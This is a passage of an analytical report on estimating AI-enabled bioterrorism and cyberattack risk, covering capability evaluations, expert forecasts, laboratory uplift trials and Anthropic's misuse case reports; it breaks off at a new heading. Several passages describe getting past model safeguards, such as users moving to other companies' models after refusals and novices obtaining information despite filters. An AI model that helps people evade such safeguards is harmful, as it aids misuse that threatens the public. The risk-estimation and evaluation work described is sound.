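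In further tests, Astra got a perfect score on exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra far outperformed the previous model on it, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break into a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the company planned to release Astra soon but to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers at first.

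The precaution proved justified within 25 days, but one case doesn't show how often such warnings are right. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 has no equally clear outcome. In a later account, Anthropic still described the decision as a response to uplift that it could no longer confidently rule out.

"Cannot rule out" can also describe either a 2 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance, and the difference matters when precautions are expensive. Suppose that a model above the threshold would cause $2 billion of expected harm a year, and that safeguards costing $50 million a year would prevent half of it. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 5 per cent. If the only way to prevent the same harm were a delay costing $500 million, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. OpenAI gave no probability when it slowed Astra, so outsiders could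 not tell which of these precautions its evidence would have justified.

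## Turning AI test results into probabilities and deaths, 2025

A developer can apply a capability threshold without estimating how much harm a model above it would do. In 2025 several researchers tried to estimate that harm. The most detailed attempt for biology came from GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considered a hypothetical trial in which AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. He then tried to estimate how much likelier an epidemic would become and how many more people would die.

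### Six inputs for a lone attacker

Righetti studied attacks by one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. He counted an outbreak as an epidemic if it caused more than 10,000 extra deaths within three years. Because he left out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, he suggested reading the result as a lower limit on the biological risk from AI. The model multiplies six inputs:

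expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as checks by suppliers and the attention of the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year, meaning that they put in at least a month of effort.
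- E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

This is the formula N × P × H again. A and R give the number of attempts (N), L, O and E give the chance that one succeeds (P), and D is the harm (H). A, R, L and O differ between three groups of people, while E is 20 per cent and D is 2.5 million for all three. An arrow in the table shows how an input changes if AI passes the thresholds described below.

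| Input | Biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The laboratory threshold is met if, in a randomised trial, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make such a virus within three months. The planning threshold is met if, in a study, graduates using AI write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale, about twice the average for RAND's teams without a chatbot.

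If AI passes both tests and nobody adds safeguards, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent (with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4) to 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Righetti also considered an AI that could design a virus that experts thought comparable to COVID-19. Adding that ability raises the annual chance to 1.3 per cent and expected deaths to 52,000 a year.

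The number of able people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the new people are mostly not biologists. In this model, biologists are ten times as likely as other graduates to try, and they account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. After the thresholds are crossed, science graduates account for about 60 per cent of the risk.

The table also shows two assumptions that aren't visible in the totals. O doesn't change, even though the planning threshold concerns the obstacles O covers. Righetti assumed that AI would help people plan, but that those who reached this stage with its help would be less capable than those who reach it now, and that the two effects would roughly cancel out. The model therefore can't show what would happen if AI passed only the planning threshold.

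The other assumption is that R doubles for everyone except biologists, because more people would try if they expected to succeed. If R stays at its old values, the inputs in the table give an annual chance of about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. So nearly half the increase comes from a guess about motives, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

### Why the inputs do not multiply out to the totals

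Multiplying the table's inputs for each group, adding the results and then multiplying by E gives an annual chance of 0.16 per cent before the thresholds and 1.1 per cent after them, close to the published figures. But multiplying these chances by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,100 and 28,000 deaths a year, twice the published 2,000 and 14,000.

Most of the gap comes from mixing a mean with a median. Righetti gave each input a range, drew random values from all the ranges 100,000 times, and reported the median result. The 2.5 million figure is a mean, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. If the distribution is lognormal, its median is 1 million, a factor of ten from each end, and a few enormous epidemics pull the mean up to about two and a half times that. Multiplying 0.15 per cent by 1 million gives 1,500 deaths, much closer to the published 2,000. Some of the remaining gap comes from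 rounding and some from adding the three groups, because the median of a sum differs from the sum of the medians.

So the "expected deaths" are medians, although an expected value is normally a mean. If the totals are also roughly lognormal, their means are about four times as high: about 8,000 deaths a year before the thresholds and 58,000 after. The difference matters when comparing the harm with the cost of preventing it. Righetti valued the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, using an American government figure of $8.75 million per life. Using the means would raise this to more than $400 billion.

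Smaller inconsistencies also make the model harder to rerun. The results tables describe O as the share of people who "would still be caught", but the figures are success rates. The rate for graduates is 26 per cent in some tables, 33 per cent in the summary and 50 per cent in the text. Still, readers can find these discrepancies only because the inputs are public, and they can enter their own inputs in an online version of the model.

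### Data at both ends and judgement in between

The best evidence is for the first and last inputs, A and D. For A, Righetti started from American records of degrees and household wealth and scaled them up to the world. For D, he used studies of natural epidemics, one with data going back to 1600. Even with this evidence, the estimate of D depends on how much weight the rarest disasters get. In most of the estimates he compared, the average was between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

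The other four inputs rest mainly on judgement. For L, he knew of no published experiment on how well novices do this kind of laboratory work (trials came later). The only explicit estimate he found came from 12 experts, who gave novices a 0 to 5 per cent chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55 to 75 per cent. His own figure for biologists was much lower, partly because most people would give up before succeeding. For O, he looked at how often people succeed at other difficult crimes. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 had succeeded (78 per cent), and two of 32 plots against American presidents had injured their target (6 per cent). He used these rates as upper and lower limits.

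R is the least certain. Past cases of terrorists seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year, and comparisons with other kinds of violence suggested about 0.1. An estimate based on the number of people with extreme beliefs went as low as 0.00002, while some survey respondents went as high as 100, which is five million times as high. Righetti thought the highest survey answers were unreasonable and chose 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3.

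He estimated E by multiplying a 40 per cent chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads. This gives 16 per cent, which he rounded to 20 per cent. He relied heavily on private conversations and, for security reasons, gave few details. When he surveyed specialists on whether a suitable virus is known, their answers formed two clusters, one low and one high, so his range for E of 10 to 40 per cent looks narrow.

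Eleven reviewers then made their own estimates with the model. Six were specialists and five were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. When AI passed both thresholds, their median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1 per cent (0.01 to 1) to 0.6 per cent (0.1 to 3.3), and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

This is weaker support than it appears, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's own reasoning, which probably influenced them. They also disagreed sharply, which the medians don't show. On several inputs, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. Among the six specialists alone, the median chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, while median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. That can happen because the median answer to each question may come from a different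 person, so a group's medians need not be consistent with one another.

The comments were more informative than the medians. Three reviewers had considered raising R but decided against it, one because it seemed too speculative. Five doubted that O was a useful input. Another reviewer wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

### Asking experts what would follow

Several of these inputs drew on a larger survey, whose respondents had not seen the GovAI model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises answers from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the survey question covered a larger epidemic than the GovAI model does,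 but one with any human cause, including laboratory accidents.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to suppose that AI had achieved a particular test result by early 2026, and then to estimate the risk in 2028. These conditional questions separated forecasts of how good AI will be from forecasts of what people will do with it, which a plain question about 2028 would mix. The Institute asked about 13 such results and, separately, when respondents expected AI to achieve them.

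The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent overall, and at 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. The overall figure already allows for some chance that AI matches the team, so the risk if it doesn't is lower than 0.3 per cent. Suppose a respondent with these estimates thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of matching the team. That possibility contributes 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 percentage points to the overall risk. The remaining 0.15 points come from the other 90 per cent of cases, so the risk in those cases is about 0.17 per cent. For this respondent, AI matching the team would raise the risk ninefold, rather than the fivefold increase found by dividing 1.5 by 0.3.

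Conditional answers also don't isolate the effect of the condition. The experts' median was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but 1.5 per cent if AI did well on a written test, even though the ability to make a virus is much closer to an attack. Respondents may have taken the test result as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in other ways too, or the difference may be noise.

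In the case where AI helped half of non-experts, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent if two safeguards were in place. Developers would keep leading models closed and protect them against users who try to get round their restrictions, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material would be legally required to check customers and orders. By these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. However, the estimates assumed safeguards that worked as described, and releases such as gpt-oss would not meet the condition that models stay closed.

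Most respondents expected AI to match the best virologists on the test only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did.

Anyone who accepted the experts' conditional answers should then have raised their estimate from 0.3 towards 1.5 per cent. But the experts' error about timing makes that change less certain. If they only underestimated how fast AI would improve, their 1.5 per cent may still be sound. If they assumed that only a much more capable system could pass, the result means less than they thought, and their 1.5 per cent was an estimate for a different situation.

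### Cybercrime, where there are incidents to count

The non-profit SaferAI chose a field with more evidence. Criminals attack computer systems every day, so analysts can estimate the harm without AI from records instead of from imagined cases. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's general method in six steps:

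1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. The team kept nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The team divided an attempt into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.
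3. Estimate each of these for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability. The team used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 flaws from real software.
5. Ask experts how each input would change if an AI could solve a given benchmark task.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation to get a range for the expected damage per year in dollars.

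For the third step, the team used reports from police forces, government agencies and security companies, mostly from the two or three years before criminals began using AI widely. One specialist checked each of the nine baselines. The records are far from complete because attackers rarely disclose their failures and victims often hide attacks. Sources also give very different values for the same statistic. Even so, these records are much better than the evidence for R in the GovAI model.

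No records connect a benchmark score to real damage, so the team used expert elicitation for the fifth step. They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every input: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the first two. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and privately make a second set of estimates, which the analysts combine.

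IDEA includes the fourth number because people tend to make ranges too narrow when asked for a set level of confidence, such as 90 per cent. Experts instead choose a range first and then state how sure they are of it. If one expert gives 10 to 40 attackers with 80 per cent confidence and another gives the same range with 50 per cent, the analysts fit a wider curve to the second answer.

Nine of the 43 specialists whom SaferAI approached took part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock up or steal data and demand payment. A full set was 50 estimates per expert per round, covering ten inputs with five benchmark tasks each. Each run of the simulation took all its inputs from one expert, picked at random. This keeps a pessimist's answers together, so the final range reflects the possibility that one outlook is wrong throughout. It also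 gives every expert equal weight, as the NRC did in 1990.

Some answers had obvious faults. One expert estimated that an input would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for the easiest task and the hardest. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed.

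### Language models as the experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of specialists, who would have taken too much time and money to recruit. They gave the model descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and asked it to make estimates as each one. The study also used this model's Cybench score to define the current state of the art.

In one of two checks on the method, the team had the AI model estimate the ransomware scenario as well and compared its estimates with those of the nine specialists. The AI's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the specialists' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than theirs, by up to 70 per cent. The risk model multiplies three quantities (attackers, attempts and damage), so if each were 70 per cent too low, the product would be too low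 by a factor of about 37. Despite the close match on probabilities, the specialists' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI's.

For the second check, one specialist read all the AI-generated estimates and looked for implausible ones. This can catch large errors, but a plausible number may still be wrong, and people who see an estimate before making their own tend to be drawn towards it. Neither check compared the estimates with actual damage, so the specialists' estimates may have been too high rather than the AI's too low.

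In the models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. An AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks would increase it further. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason given in the AI-generated explanations was that current tools might mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause, as the AI model often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one.

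Overlooking rare, expensive attacks can make AI appear to lower the risk. Suppose nine in ten attacks cost $1 million and the tenth costs $41 million, so the average is $5 million. If an estimator forgets the expensive one and predicts that attacks with AI will cost about $2 million each, the estimated average falls by more than half even though the typical attack costs twice as much.

The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact figures for decisions. They considered the figures more useful for comparisons, such as which kind of defence to improve first.

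### Useful numbers or false precision?

Supporters of such estimates argue mainly that analysts have to show their assumptions when they give numbers. In the GovAI model, a panel can see that nearly half of the increase depends on R doubling, and that three reviewers left R unchanged. Two people who argue only about whether AI makes bioterrorism "significantly" more likely might never discover that they disagree about motives but agree about laboratories.

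Numerical estimates can also be compared with a limit. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Righetti compared his totals with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and concluded that passing both thresholds would meet that definition. His estimate without AI, 2,000 deaths a year, would arguably meet it too, so the comparison makes sense only for the risk AI adds.

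The argument against reporting these estimates is that a guess written as 0.15 per cent looks like a measurement. People will quote the figure without its range, and the range is also a judgement. Righetti acknowledges that analysts using similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. He also warned his reviewers that splitting an event into many steps can make it seem less likely than it is, because people forget that someone who has completed the early steps is probably good at the later ones. The comparison with aviation is also open to objection, because engineers can base their estimates on tests of aircraft parts and counts of flights.

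Each side has a point about a different use of the numbers. The absolute risk in the GovAI model could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because R could be. The sevenfold increase is more reliable, because an error in R that applies to everyone cancels out, as the infection rate did in Gryphon Scientific's ratios. For the same reason, the overlap between the two published ranges (0.02 to 1.4 per cent and 0.15 to 13 per cent) doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost still requires the absolute risk, so the critics' objection is strongest for that use, unless the panel would make the same decision at 0.15 per cent and at 13 per cent.

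### What quiet decades could show

Analysts can check a forecast of ten times as much cyber damage against the yearly totals, but they can't check a forecast of epidemics started by lone attackers that way. The table uses the formula (1 − p)ⁿ to give the chance of seeing no such epidemic.

| Years | If the risk is 0.15 per cent a year | If the risk is 1.0 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97% | 82% |
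| 50 | 93% | 61% |
| 100 | 86% | 37% |
| 300 | 64% | 5% |

Fifty quiet years are likely at either level of risk, so someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible would end up only 61 per cent confident in the lower one. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 340 quiet years, and AI would have to stay the same throughout. A quiet record can be stronger evidence against the top of the range. If the risk were 13 per cent a year, the chance of 20 quiet years would be only 6 per cent.

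Counting failed attempts would be a faster test than waiting for an epidemic, because they should be much more common. If science graduates who would fail are as likely to try as those who would succeed, the baseline inputs imply 0.6 serious attempts a year by science graduates (20 million × 0.03 per million), or about 18 in 30 years. A search of public records done for Righetti found about two comparable cases in roughly that time. R may be too high, or most attempts may never become public. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people in the United States who try to use the poison ricin is more than 30 times what public records show. Police and intelligence agencies could check the estimate of 18 against their unpublished cases.

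## Laboratory trials and the forecasts they tested, 2025 to 2026

When Righetti built his model of bioterrorism, he had to guess how often novices would succeed at the laboratory work, because nobody had published an experiment on it. In the summer of 2025 he helped run one. Active Site, a non-profit that studies how AI affects biological skills, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. During the trial, 77 forecasters predicted the result, so it also tested the kind of judgement that models like his use when measurements are missing.

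### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Most participants were undergraduates from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with equipment and materials but no protocols. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

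The five tasks used low-risk materials and together imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them were "core" tasks, and the main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three. The percentages for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
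|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row represents five people without AI and four with it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. People with AI also succeeded in growing their cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

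An analyst could also go badly wrong by multiplying the success rates in the table. For the internet group, 55 × 18 × 12 per cent gives 1.2 per cent, less than a fifth of the share who completed all three tasks. One reason is that participants could attempt the virus only after growing cells. Another, which Righetti had warned his reviewers about, is that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. The same multiplication gives 2.0 per cent for the AI group, so it would have suggested that AI helped, when in fact slightly more people in the internet group completed all three tasks.

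### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions for the core tasks. The last two columns below are calculated from those medians.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
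|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

All the groups overestimated how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, though, so the gap could partly be chance. They also expected AI to raise success rates by a smaller factor than the other groups did, and their estimate of that factor was the closest. A panel choosing experts for a model should therefore ask which quantity the model needs, since virologists would have been a poor source for the baseline success rate here but perhaps a good one for the multiplier.

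The survey also allowed a rough version of Cooke's test of experts. Respondents had estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent among all respondents and 0.18 per cent among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, none of whom was a virologist. Accurate predictions about students in a laboratory are weak evidence that someone can predict outbreaks, but most such estimates are checked even less.

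### Should the outbreak estimate have moved further?

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. On the outbreak question, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This fall is uncertain because the main text gives the starting median for all 77 as 0.3 per cent, but a footnote implies that it was 0.2.

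A small change in the forecasts was reasonable, because the question covered laboratory accidents, trained biologists and states as well as novices with AI. If a respondent had attributed a third of the 0.3 per cent to novices with AI, and the trial had persuaded them to drop all of it, their forecast would still have been 0.2 per cent. Respondents were also forecasting for 2028, when people will have much better models than those in the trial.

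The respondents' answers to another question suggest that they might have lowered their estimates somewhat further. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the AI group succeeded, and 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did. The forecasters had expected 27 per cent to succeed in the real trial and then learned that 5 per cent had, so the same relationship would have cut their estimate by more than half. But a trial of 2026 models would be better evidence about 2028 than a trial of 2025 models. The difference between a fall of a third and a fall of a half is also small compared with the original disagreement, in which a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more.

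That disagreement narrowed in some of the later answers, which Parry and colleagues call greater consensus. But the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so they may have moved towards the middle of the group without learning anything about outbreaks.

### How large a benefit could the trial have missed?

Headlines about the trial could truthfully say that AI made no significant difference. Someone preparing a worst-case estimate needs to know the largest benefit that the data still allow. Hong and colleagues give three versions of the ratio between the success rates with and without AI:

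| Measure | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All core tasks, as counted | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All core tasks, from a statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the same model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The model combines results from all five tasks and allows for differences in people's ability, so it uses far more information than the nine successes alone. The team chose it after seeing the data, which calls for some caution, but other versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates. Under this model, there is a 78 per cent chance that AI gave people any help in completing the core tasks.

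The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the actual rates were lower. At those rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36 per cent of the time, and a tripling 73 per cent. A cautious analyst should therefore use a value of about 2.35 for the core tasks, rather than the 1 suggested by the headline result.

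In the GovAI model, multiplying the laboratory success of graduates and other people by 2.35, and changing nothing else, raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.16 to 0.22 per cent. If AI also raised the success of biologists with doctorates by that factor, the chance would be 0.38 per cent. Novices contribute little in the model because few of them can do the other steps or want to try. Most of the possible increase therefore depends on people Active Site did not test.

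The trial gives firmer evidence on whether AI had reached Righetti's threshold for concern, a gain of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. Hong and colleagues found that the group with AI did 1.4 points worse, with an interval from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better, which excludes a gain of 10 points. The comparison is loose, because the trial was a month shorter than the one Righetti imagined and the participants had less education, but the tasks were easier than making influenza. On balance, the models of mid-2025 were probably below his threshold.

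All these intervals account only for chance variation from having a limited number of participants, not for the differences between a student in a trial and an attacker. Participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions, and 40 per cent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work, though a determined attacker could do both. Other features made the tasks easier than a real attack, because the team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not require anyone to join the steps together. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", the phrase that OpenAI's researchers had used for gpt-oss.

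The models in the trial are also old now. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after it ended. Righetti argued in a post for METR (2026) that developers should use quick tests for each release and check those tests with a trial about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for this industry. Righetti's plan assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards after bad trial results, and he says it doesn't work for irreversible releases, which would include open-weight models.

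### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave almost the opposite impression. It tested 57 novices on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI outscored the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

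The study has weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, and everyone knew whether they had AI. But its lowest plausible gain, 2.63, is about the same as the highest plausible gain in the Active Site trial, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that this study was a computer test and involved no laboratory work.

Novices lack what biologists call tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from a mentor and through many small failures. Even moving a drop of liquid takes practice, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. If the lack of this skill is the main obstacle, a model that answers every question correctly will still not make a novice dangerous.

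Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, argue that developers who rely on this obstacle have a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. Their examples show that words can convey more of a technical project than sceptics assume. They don't show how often a novice would succeed by following the words, or how many other would-be bomb-makers gave up.

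The Active Site trial provides some evidence for each side. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work. But growing cells, which the team had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, was the easiest core task, and more than half of the people without AI managed it. The AI group did worst, relative to the other group, at assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security Newswire in November 2026, also found frequent wrong advice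 and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

The 2025 result should remain informative for years if novices failed because they lacked manual skill, but it becomes less informative with each more accurate model if they failed because the AI was wrong. The transcripts suggest that AI errors caused at least part of the failure, so I would not apply the 1.3 to the models of late 2026 without raising the upper end of its interval.

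Novices may also be bad at using the help they have. On SecureBio's virology test, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on several tests. Some of the gap on the virology test exists because the novices used older models than the ones tested alone, but a person who copied a good model's answers would often have done better than one who worked with it.

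### Testing people who already know biology

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates for its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. In a trial with 33 participants, those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 for written plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but assessors considered none of the plans fully workable.

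The average plan score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, a gain of about 1.7 times. In the GovAI model, a modest gain for biologists could matter more than a large one for novices. But a plan's score is not its probability of success. If assessors would give 0.9 to a plan that works, the rise might change the chance of success greatly or hardly at all. Nobody appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the lab.

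*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the other trials in a table. Most are too small to support firm conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic reported ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, and found no evidence of uplift in a laboratory pilot with eight people. Another pilot, with ten people, favoured AI but was too small to be conclusive.

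In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a comparison of its Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese competitor, in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Two groups of ten novices each used one of the models to write plans for reconstructing a virus, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection reported no significant difference and concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. If both models had tripled everyone's scores, the comparison between them would look the same. At most, the trial could have shown that Beam adds little to the risk from Kimi K3, but with groups this small it would more often than not miss a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

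### Attempts without harm

All these trials studied what people can do with AI. There was less evidence of what people try to do with it until September 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases of possible biological misuse. Anthropic knew of no earlier report of this kind from a company.

In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that concealed its users' location. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and later sent other companies' models requests that Claude would refuse. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals.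 Filters on the stronger models confined this work to the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged the help limited and mainly clerical. Another user had a stronger model draft an entire application for research on pox viruses in about an hour. The last two cases involved toxins. Their stated aims were mostly medical, and the filters largely let them through by design.

The users were working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence that AI-assisted biological threats are imminent. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, described the research in similar terms, as work that "could have led to biological weapons". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went well beyond the report by saying that scientists had used the models "to develop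 biological weapons".

Such cases are a poor count of N, the number of attempts in a year, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and can see only its own customers. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. To scale up from any of these numbers, an analyst would need to know what share of cases Anthropic detects. If a company finds five real attempts in a year, the total is ten if it detects half of all attempts, but 500 if it detects one in a hundred.

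The absence of harm is also weak evidence about P, the chance of success. If all five cases had been genuine attempts to build a weapon and all had failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on P would still be 45 per cent per attempt. Since they may not have been attempts, the data don't justify even that limit.

The cases are more useful for checking a model's structure. The GovAI model covers small groups acting without a state, but several of these users worked on state-supported research and already had laboratories. A model that excludes such people will miss any risk they add. The cases also provide some evidence of how much a safeguard achieves. The filters kept the bird flu researcher from using Anthropic's best models, which probably reduced the help that person got. For the chikungunya platform, the effect of a refusal depended on how the next company's model would respond.

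## What AI developers tell reviewers and the public, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders know about these filters mainly because Anthropic has described them. In February 2026 the company began publishing risk reports, in which it rates the danger of a catastrophe from its models after accounting for its safeguards. Unlike a capability threshold, this rating also depends on who might misuse a model and whether the filters would stop them.

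### What Anthropic has promised

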